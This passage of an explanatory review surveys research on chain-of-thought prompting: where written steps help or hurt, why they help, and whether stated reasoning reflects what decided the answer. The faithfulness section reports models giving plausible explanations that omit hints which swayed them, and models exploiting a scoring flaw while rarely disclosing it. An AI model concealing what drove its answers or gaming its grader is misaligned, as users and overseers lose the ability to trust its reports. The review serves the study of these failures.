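In the third task, the model learns to sort ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the class 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique color identifies it exactly. The model goes through the list up to 15 times, stopping once it gets every vehicle right. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when answering directly and 12.5 when writing out steps. With steps, it got stuck at about eight correct out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% feature. The earlier feedback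 was still in the prompt, so the model only had to find the same color and repeat its label.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, with steps | Claude 3 Opus, direct | Claude 3 Opus, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a face (% correct) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| Learning classes with exceptions (passes needed) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Spotting a contradiction (% correct) | 53.2 | 93.9 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
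| Tilting cups (% correct) | 38 | 40 | 42 | 38 |
| Choosing among similar apartments (% correct) | 47 | 45 | 35 | 50 |

The last three rows are the tasks where Liu and colleagues didn't expect the human result to carry over to models. People who first explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. On the same task, GPT-4o started near chance and gained 40 points from writing steps, although Claude 3 Opus lost four. In the cup task, people do better when they imagine tilting two cups of water than when they reason in words. Models have no experience of movement to draw on, and writing steps made no significant difference. In the apartment task, people had to remember 48 statements they had seen only briefly, whereas the models had all 320 statements in the prompt and could add up the advantages.

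These explanations are plausible, but they make the analogy hard to refute, because any mismatch can be explained by some difference between people and models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may instead have removed the harmful effect themselves when they adapted the last three tasks for models.

The approach is still a good way to find failures. In a poster on the work, the team compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues, and found significantly more losses from chain of thought in their own set, and larger ones. The comparison doesn't measure how often users give models tasks like these.

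### Finding a rule and following one

Two of the three tasks on which chain of thought hurts performance require the model to find a pattern in examples. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets of this kind. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed an unstated rule, and the model had to produce the output for a new input. Direct answering beat chain of thought by 5.1 points on average. The relative gap was largest on symbolic grid puzzles, so chain of thought doesn't help on every symbolic task.

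Whether the model has the rule seems to matter more. With least-to-most prompting, models had solved almost all of SCAN, one of the nine datasets, but the exemplars showed them how to split and translate the commands. Zheng and colleagues supplied only inputs and outputs. When they tested the stages separately on two datasets, models were worse at working out a rule than at applying one they were given.

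The distance between the examples and the answer also contributed to the losses. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down before answering, and accuracy generally fell as this text got longer. Accuracy partly recovered when a model's written reasoning was placed before the examples, so that it no longer separated them from the answer.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in games with hidden rules. Most models inferred more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, scored below 25%. However, this comparison uses different models, and the DeepSeek reasoning model was a small 32-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o also graded all the answers, including its own.

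Jin and colleagues explain the losses with a simple model of error. If e is the distance between the model's current belief and the right answer, step k changes it to

e_k = (1 − γα) e_{k−1} − γε

Here α is how well the step addresses what is still wrong, ε is random error and γ is how far the step moves the belief. Each useful step removes part of the old error and adds some new error. Suppose a step cuts the squared error to a quarter and then adds 3. An error of 100 falls to 28, 10 and then 5.5, while an error of 1 rises to 3.25 and then 3.8. Both approach 4. Steps therefore help when the first guess is poor and hurt when it is already good. This fits Liu and colleagues' remark that a model must do reasonably well without steps before steps can make it worse.

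Jin and colleagues go further and derive a best number of steps, after which error rises again. In the example above, error never rises again because every step is equally good. It would rise again only if something changed along the way, such as later steps being less relevant than earlier ones.

### Easy questions and newer models

One objection to Sprague and colleagues' result is that many of their non-math questions don't need step-by-step reasoning. One CommonsenseQA question is where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works, and the answer is a bookstore. GPT-4o scored 95.5% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, without a chain of thought, which left little room for improvement. The lack of a gain on such datasets is good evidence that steps are unnecessary there, but weak evidence about harder non-math questions.

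Averages can hide the effect of thinking on harder questions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared model judges' verdicts with thinking on and off. On ordinary chat responses, both modes were right 93.4% of the time, so thinking could make little difference. On a harder set of chat comparisons, thinking gave the right verdict in 22.5% of cases where judges failed without it.

Later experiments mostly switch a model's reasoning mode on and off, which is a slightly different test because a model with the mode off may still write steps in its answer unless the prompt prevents it. The broad pattern is still the same as in 2024. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, in which more reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, logic and strategic games. Results on simple factual questions improved little or not at all, and some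 got worse.

The effect of a chain of thought also depends on difficulty within a single type of task. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested pairs of models, one with long reasoning and one without, on puzzles of adjustable complexity. On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The models with it did better at medium complexity, and both kinds failed on the hardest puzzles. The complexity at which they failed is specific to models of early 2025, but short answers have since shown an advantage on easy problems again.

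Character manipulation is one such case. In 2022, joining the last letters of names was among the clearest successes for chain-of-thought prompting. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Gemma4-31B did equally well with thinking on or off on four tasks it had nearly mastered. Qwen3.6-27B did worse with thinking on, scoring 0.819 when given one example, compared with 0.899 with thinking off. As models get better at answering directly, a task can stop gaining from a chain of thought. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a related finding that the optimal chain of thought gets shorter as models become more capable.

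Results on everyday reasoning are mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means when the literal reading is wrong. It hurt on some questions about physics and the scope of words, where further reasoning sometimes replaced a right first answer with a wrong one. On questions about other people's beliefs and intentions, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. This may be partly because hard questions prompt longer reasoning, but limiting thinking tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that length itself did some of the harm. Misleading information in the prompt can also shrink or reverse the gain from thinking. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), the gain fell from about 10 points to 2 or 3 for a Qwen model, and a Hunyuan model did worse with thinking than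 without it when the prompt contained two misleading pieces of information.

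## What the text before the answer contributes

Writing out steps helps most on math and symbolic problems, and the text could produce that gain in several ways. Researchers try to distinguish between these explanations by altering the text and measuring how much of the gain remains.

| Explanation | What the text would do | What should happen if the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| More serial computation | let each pass through the network build on earlier ones | meaningless tokens can't replace steps when a problem needs many dependent operations |
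| Useful intermediate results | store values that the answer depends on | a wrong value leads to a wrong answer |
| Recall | bring relevant facts into the context | relevant facts help, unrelated text doesn't |
| Imitation of a format | show the model what kind of output to write | exemplars with invalid steps work about as well as valid ones |
| More tokens | add passes, whatever the tokens are | dots or unrelated text help as much as steps |

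Serial computation and intermediate results usually go together, because a written result is what carries the computation from one pass to the next.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, someone swaps two of them at a time, and we want to know which cup is first after 1,000 swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE, then swapping positions 2 and 4 gives BDCAE, and then swapping positions 1 and 5 gives EDCAB.

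A model that writes out the row after every swap needs only the last row and the next swap to write each new line, so each line takes the same small amount of work however long the series is. A model that answers at once has to combine all the swaps in a single run through its layers. It can do this in parallel by combining the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and then combining those results in pairs. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, but the number of layers stays the same.

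Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that no shortcut can avoid the extra rounds if a standard conjecture holds. A transformer (the type of network behind these language models) with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of logic gates. Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the logarithm of the input length. The conjecture, which complexity theorists widely believe, is that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If it does, tracking five cups is one of them. Five is the smallest number of cups for which this holds, since circuits of fixed depth can track four.

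Written steps remove the limit. In the proof, each written token holds the output of one logic gate, and the model uses attention to retrieve the earlier outputs it needs for later tokens. A model that writes T tokens can therefore simulate any circuit with T gates. Li and colleagues use this to argue that the dots in the 2022 ablation didn't help because a dot carries no result back to the bottom layer.

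The same holds for more familiar mathematics. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using a finite set of numbers. Under the same conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can answer all such problems directly. But a five-layer transformer whose width doesn't depend on the problem's length can evaluate any of the expressions if it writes out the steps.

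The number of steps needed depends on the problem. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that steps add little if their number grows only as the logarithm of the input length, which would be about ten steps for 1,000 tokens. They knew of no reasoning problem on which so few steps would help. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can track the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

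### What the proofs leave open

Under these theorems, direct answering fails once the input is long enough, but for a large model, that length may be very great. If each round of pairing up swaps took four layers, a model with 126 layers could fit in 31 rounds, enough for about two billion swaps, far more than anyone would put in a prompt. Lack of depth therefore can't be the whole reason large models fail on GSM8K's much shorter problems without written steps. More likely, the models never learned in training to do that work in a single pass. After training with Stepwise Internalization, even GPT-2 Small could multiply nine-digit numbers directly.

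The positive results show only that some setting of the parameters would solve the problem, not that training produces it. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. A model that can execute a procedure still has to pick the right one for a question in ordinary language.

Experiments with small models support the theory. Li and colleagues trained transformers on series of rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate for guessing among five, whereas even shallow models solved the task with steps. The model still failed in a control condition where it learned to predict the same intermediate arrangements while reading the input but didn't get them back as input. As in Nye and colleagues' scratchpad control, seeing the steps in training was not enough. In the same control condition,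 shallow models managed reasonably long inputs when the task was to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 7, which shallow circuits can do.

Feng and colleagues report a similar contrast on four tasks. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on written steps learned to produce whole solutions and handled inputs longer than those in training.

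### Exemplars with invalid reasoning

If a model learns how to reason from exemplars, invalid reasoning in them should make its own reasoning worse. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this with the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to get 39. The team rewrote every exemplar this way but kept the correct final answers. They also tried exemplars that were out of order or irrelevant to the question.

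| Exemplars in the prompt | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 |
| Valid steps with different numbers | 27.5 |
| Right calculations, sentences in the wrong order | 25.8 |
| Steps about a different story with different numbers | 11.0 |

The model didn't copy the faulty logic. When it got an answer right after invalid exemplars, its own steps were almost always sound. Wang, Min and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason in pretraining, and that exemplars mainly show what the output should look like. The exemplars do have to fit the question, though. With the exemplars from the last row, the model wrote irrelevant steps for 15 of 20 problems that the team checked. (These exemplars also gave wrong answers to their own questions, which may explain part of the drop.)

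Valid reasoning in the exemplars matters, but less than most people would have guessed. According to the abstract, invalid exemplars achieve over 80–90% of the performance of valid ones, but that is a share of the total score, which includes points the model gets without any reasoning steps. Invalid exemplars kept 73% of the gain over the answer-only baseline (24.1 of 33.1 points). The two prompts led to different outcomes on 196 of the 800 questions, and valid exemplars did better on 134 of those. If validity made no difference, the split would be close to even.

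In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four exemplars, each with a correct explanation and another labeled as wrong. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.2% with correct explanations alone to 79.0% with both. They suggest that the model learns which mistakes to avoid, but in their first tests every kind of wrong explanation helped, including ones about an unrelated story, so the particular mistake can't have mattered much. Their baseline may also have been weak, since ordinary chain-of-thought exemplars did worse than answer-only ones on two sets of easier word problems.

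Exemplars matter less for models that already write steps. None of the alterations had much effect on Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on chains of thought for both kinds of task in the experiment. Even valid exemplars can make a reasoning model's answers worse. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that these models often copy steps, and sometimes the conclusion, from an exemplar that shares a lot of wording with the question.

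All of these experiments changed the steps in the exemplars. The model still wrote its own steps for each new question, so the results provide little evidence about whether it needed to write them.

### Dots in models trained to use them

In 2023 tests, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens before the answer than without them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked whether a model could learn to use filler tokens.

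In the main task, the model reads a list of short strings of digits and decides whether any three add up to zero in every position, ignoring tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A written solution adds up every pair and checks whether a third string brings the total to zero. The pairs don't depend on one another, so the network can check them in parallel. Each dot's hidden state can hold the sum for one pair, and the next layer can check for the third string.

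A small four-layer Llama model solved all the problems with 12 strings when it had dots before the answer. Without dots, it got 66% right, close to guessing on this test, even after five times as many training steps. In a second task, the filler was a repeat of the input. Accuracy in the best runs was 93.6% with this repetition, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with no text before the answer. So extra tokens can help even when they add no new information.

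Models trained only on problems with dots did no better than models without dots. To benefit from the dots, they needed a training mixture that also included written solutions of the pair-by-pair kind. When later steps in the written solutions depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human explanations, the ability failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine runs.

Dots also have a theoretical limit, because a transformer remains inside TC⁰ even if the number of dots grows polynomially with the input. The dots let it do more work in parallel, but they don't let it feed a result back to the bottom layer. Under the same conjecture as before, polynomially many dots would not be enough for it to track five cups through an arbitrarily long series.

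### Filler text in recent models

Pfau and colleagues thought that filler was unlikely to help the language models of 2024 but might help larger ones. It now helps some models that had no special training to use it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. They mainly tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models with public weights that had not been trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing.

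| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler (%) | Kimi K2, without and with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact and a sum | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Two facts and a sum | atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon added together | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Last letter of a name | capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Chained equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, find 3da − 79 | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

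To solve the equations, the model has to get from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164 without writing the numbers in between. Dots nearly doubled DeepSeek's accuracy on these problems, but it still got 39% of them wrong.

Regular sequences worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the model can't use tokens to work on a question that comes after them. Not every large model benefits. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition. With its written reasoning switched off, the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 improved from 31% to 46% on the equations when given filler. Brauer and colleagues also cite tests by Greenblatt, in which counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

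The team then converted the hidden states at the dots into the tokens they most resembled, to see what the models computed there. When DeepSeek added two facts, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both facts were usually there but the sum was missing. To test whether these states affected the answer, the team replaced the stored keys and values at the dots with those from another question. On the equations, this changed the answer 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases the model gave exactly the other question's answer. These effects are modest, but a model that ignored the dots would not have changed its answer.

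With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order as when the model answered at once, from lower to higher layers, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared right before the model wrote it down. The dots therefore seem to help the model make better use of a single pass, as the theory would suggest.

### Search records from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested text that looks like reasoning but belongs to a different problem. They trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30 × 30 maze. Some models learned from mazes and paths only. Others also learned to write a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm. The record lists the squares A* examines and their estimated distance from the goal. A third group trained on shuffled records, so that each maze came with the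 record of a search through a different maze.

On mazes without loops, models trained only on paths solved 10.0%, those also trained on correct records solved 79.9%, and those trained on shuffled records solved 83.3%. Models trained and tested on mazes with loops solved 56.2% with correct records and 89.1% with shuffled ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions didn't make those solutions more likely to come with correct records. In the model trained on correct records of mazes with loops, accuracy rose to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths that came with a flawless record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

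For this task, the result shows that the text does not help by recording a search of the maze being solved. Most likely, the extra tokens let the model compute the path in its hidden states while it writes about another maze. Replacing the text with an equal number of dots would test this more directly.

The result may not extend to arithmetic. The solution to a maze is a long list of moves, and each move the model writes is a useful intermediate result for the next, whereas the answer to a word problem is usually one number. The content of the records also mattered in some cases. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled only some of the records and recovered when they shuffled nearly all of them. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. A model that usually gets a useful record may learn to rely on it and make mistakes when the record is useless,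 while a model that never gets one learns to work without it.

The length of the record was also a poor guide to difficulty. Across all the test mazes, record length had almost no linear correlation with the length of the real search (0.008 for the model trained on mazes without loops). But on mazes like those in its training data, that model's record lengths put the mazes in almost the same order as the real search lengths did. *Position* (2025) argues more generally against treating intermediate tokens as thoughts, or their number as a measure of effort.

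### Tasks unlike the training data

Another possibility is that models imitate the steps they saw in training and can't do much beyond them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. They used two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote the result of each.

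The models got everything right on combinations from the training data. When the researchers left out one of the four combinations and tested only that one, accuracy fell to 0.01%, though the models still got the first step right. For example, a model that had never seen the alphabet shift applied twice would correctly turn APPLE into NCCYR, then move the first letter to the end as in the combinations it knew. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five. But a model quickly learned the new kind of example when about 0.015% of the training data was of that kind.

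The researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and support this with an inequality:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a sampling term

Here B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the training and test data differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The inequality holds for any model, with or without written steps, and gives only an upper limit on the loss. If the test problems never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. The loss can't exceed B, so the inequality can't be used to predict how a model will do on unfamiliar problems.

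The experiments are better evidence, but they test an extreme case. Training on only three combinations of two operations gives a model little basis for learning that the operations are independent. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the same kind of data. They acknowledge that letter puzzles don't capture the variety of natural language and that the training data of commercial models is unknown. Their results also don't show that chains of thought are more brittle than direct answers. Feng and colleagues' models did extend their steps to longer inputs, so failure on new lengths isn't inevitable.

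### Which explanations fit which tasks

For long calculations in which every step depends on the last, the best-supported explanation of why written steps help is that they let the model compute serially, using each written result in the next step. The proofs, the five-item experiment and the 2022 ablations support this explanation, and Sprague and colleagues' finding that steps help mainly with carrying out a plan is consistent with it. In theory, shorter problems don't require written steps, but models often need them anyway because training hasn't taught them to do the work internally. This need should shrink as models improve, and the results on chained equations suggest that it already has.

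Filler tokens can be enough without written steps when parts of a problem can be worked out in parallel and the model has learned to use the extra tokens. Filler also helps recent models on short chains of facts or equations. None of the filler experiments shows that filler could replace the written steps in a long solution.

Imitation of a format explains why exemplars with bad logic still work, and why "Let's think step by step" works without exemplars. It explains how a prompt gets a model to write steps, but not why those steps improve its answers.

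Recall seems to matter when one fact leads to another. Wang, Min and colleagues found that valid exemplars raised the score on Bamboogle from 20.6 to 45.2. One Bamboogle question asks for the grandchild of the Nepalese king Dambar Shah. Once the model has written the name of the king's son, it can use that name to recall the grandson. A question that needs only one fact has no intermediate fact to help in this way. Kurtulush found no gain from a chain of thought on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the models already answered well without one.

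## Whether the stated reasoning is what decided the answer

A chain of thought can raise accuracy without showing why the model chose its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps reflect what determined the answer, but researchers use the word for three different properties. A chain is valid if its steps are correct and lead to the conclusion. The answer depends on the chain if changing the steps would change the answer. The chain discloses an influence if it mentions something that swayed the answer, such as a user's guess. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out much the same three requirements and calls a chain faithful only if it meets them all.

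One of their examples is the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. In a valid chain, the model calculates that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. If the model instead writes that the third side is 16 cm but still adds 13 and answers 30, the chain is invalid, and the answer did not depend on the wrong number. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the source, that is a failure of disclosure. If the line had given the correct total, the chain could look flawless whether the model added the numbers or copied the result.

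### Hints that the explanation leaves out

The usual test of disclosure adds a hint to a question and checks whether the chain mentions the hint when it changes the answer. Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. They arranged the options so that the right answer in every exemplar was "(A)". Models then wrote reasoning that justified "(A)" on a new question, as Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% when GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 were pushed towards wrong answers, and the explanations never mentioned the order of the options. The 36% figure may not come from the "(A)" test, because Turpin and colleagues tested three kinds of bias.

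Chua and colleagues, including Turpin, extended the test to nine kinds of bias. They measured how much more often GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. A suggestion from the user raised the rate by 23 percentage points. Black squares that marked the right answers in the prompt's examples and a wrong answer in the new question raised it by 52 points. The team then read 1,040 answers that had followed a bias. For most kinds of bias, none of the explanations mentioned the bias. GPT-3.5 acknowledged a user's suggestion in 4% of cases.

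The explanations often looked reasonable. On a question about oil spills, GPT-3.5 normally generated an argument that a spill reduces the supply of nutrients, which supported option A. When the prompt contained a hint toward B, it generated an argument that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. The second argument alone would give a reader little reason to suspect a hint. On MMLU, 27.2% of all responses gave the answer favored by a bias and supported it with a logically coherent argument, so checking the logic would not catch them.

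Chua and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to give the same reasoning on biased prompts as on neutral ones. The effect of a user's suggestion fell from 23 points to 3. Across the other eight biases, the effect fell from 43 to 27, compared with 38 after a similar amount of ordinary training. The model did not become more open about users' suggestions. It never acknowledged them after training, but they influenced its answers less.

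In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Outcome-based reinforcement learning increased disclosure only at first. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that disclosure leveled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. When models learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring, they disclosed it less than 2% of the time.

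Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found much higher rates of acknowledging hints, from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints, almost twice the earlier figure. But these rates depend heavily on how acknowledgment is scored, as the results by type of hint show.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by a single judge (%) | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel (%) |
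|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| The answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether each chain relied on the hint. The other method first searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the remaining chains to three model judges. This difference in method alone changed the result for the professor's hint by 43 points. Young's hints were also more explicit than Chen's, and the DeepSeek service may have changed in the meantime. The rise from 39% to 74.8% is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek-R1 became more open.

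How often a model discloses a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In tests by Cornish and Rogers (2025) on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in fewer than 2%, a difference that a single disclosure rate for the model would not show.

A reasoning model's final response discloses less than its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that had followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, words from the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the response, while in 0.5% they appeared only in the response. Many users see only the response. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI returns summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default.

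Some evidence of a hint's influence comes from a model's internal activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on these activations to predict when a model would rationalize a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. The probes could do this before the model had written any of its reasoning.

### Does silence make a chain unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, when a few sentences can't list everything that affected a large network. When a hint changed the answer of one of their three models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, the chain of thought left out the hint at least 80% of the time. Yet replacing those chains with three dots often changed the answer again, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. Many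 of these answers therefore depended on the chain even though it left out the hint.

They also found that a hint can change the answer by changing the argument in the chain, even if the chain never mentions the hint. For example, GPT-3.5 may have needed the argument about oil breaking down to reach B, even though it argued for B only because of the hint.

Their evidence for incompleteness is weaker. They sampled many chains per question and counted how often at least one acknowledged the hint. With 16 samples and the professor's hint, one model came close to 90%. But a model would reach about 89% (1 − 0.87^16) even if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, and a person who read one chain would then usually find no mention of the hint. Extra samples hardly raised the rate for the black-square and metadata hints.

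### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the stated reasoning by editing the chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 chains per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut chains short after each sentence, inserted mistakes, reworded the text or replaced it with dots.

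In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model's original chain of thought multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model continued from the mistake and got 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67%. The researchers describe this as picking the nearest option, but 7.2% was slightly nearer. The model still followed the inserted mistake to a wrong answer, which is clear evidence that its answer depended on the stated reasoning.

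Each score below is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers made the edit. LogiQA contains logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, ARC Easy contains school science questions, and the task in HellaSwag is to choose the best continuation of a text.

| Task | Chain cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without steps (%) | Accuracy with steps (%) |
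|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

An answer can depend on the chain without being more accurate for it. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag accuracy fell by almost five points. Rewording the chain hardly affected accuracy, which counts against the idea that the chain's wording carried hidden information useful to the model. Replacing the chain with dots gave no gain, though some recent models benefit from them.

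Lanham and colleagues also compared how often writing a chain of thought changed the answers of models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, models relied less on the chain as they grew larger or the sums became easier. The researchers concluded that larger models give less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

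A simpler explanation is that the larger models could already answer more of the questions without written steps. The 175-billion-parameter model got 96% of ARC Easy right both with and without steps, so its two answers must match on at least 92% of the questions, whatever the steps contain. Counting changed answers therefore can't show much dependence on the steps in this case, even if they describe exactly how the model solves such questions.

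Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a further problem at the other end of the scale. Small models often gave the same answer with and without steps because they favored a certain letter. To correct for this, the researchers divided one rate of agreement by another:

U = P(same answer with and without steps) / P(same letter after shuffling the options)

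The second probability comes from two direct answers to the same question, with the options in different orders. A model that always picks A scores 1 on both probabilities, so its preference no longer makes it look less faithful than a model that guesses. After this correction, unfaithfulness dropped sharply for the weaker models, and the measure had a strong positive correlation with accuracy (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues reproduced the trend with model size under some conditions, but they doubt that the measure captures faithfulness.

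A model may not need its chain to answer a question but still follow a misleading one, so removing a chain and replacing it with a wrong one are different tests. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), removing the chain changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Replacing it with a wrong chain changed more answers, and on a task about anachronisms it changed over half of them for every model.

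The position of an edit also matters. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point in a chain after which the model would already give its final answer if stopped. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the text before this point, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they corrupted the text after it. In the later text, the model often seemed to challenge or recheck its answer, but these passages had little effect on the result.

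Expressions of doubt do sometimes matter. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that paraphrasing a reasoning model's chain removed such expressions and lowered accuracy, whereas rewording had done little harm in 2023. The two recent results may be consistent if doubt helps before the model settles on an answer and mostly doesn't affect the answer afterwards.

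An unchanged answer is also ambiguous when the edit inserts an error, because the model may have ignored the error or corrected it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates models' responses into bypassing the error, correcting it and following it. In one puzzle, the inserted step placed A left of B and B left of C, then wrongly concluded that A was right of C. The model followed the step and gave the order C, A, B. Counting changed answers would miss a correction, so it can understate how closely a model uses its chain.

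This makes the tests risky as training targets. *CRoS* (2026) describes how rewarding a model for changing its answer after its chain of thought is edited raises its test score but makes its reasoning worse. When the edit cut the chain short, models learned to write less informative chains and relied more on guessing. When the edit inserted a mistake, they learned to explore less and correct themselves less.

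### Clues that the model has to work out

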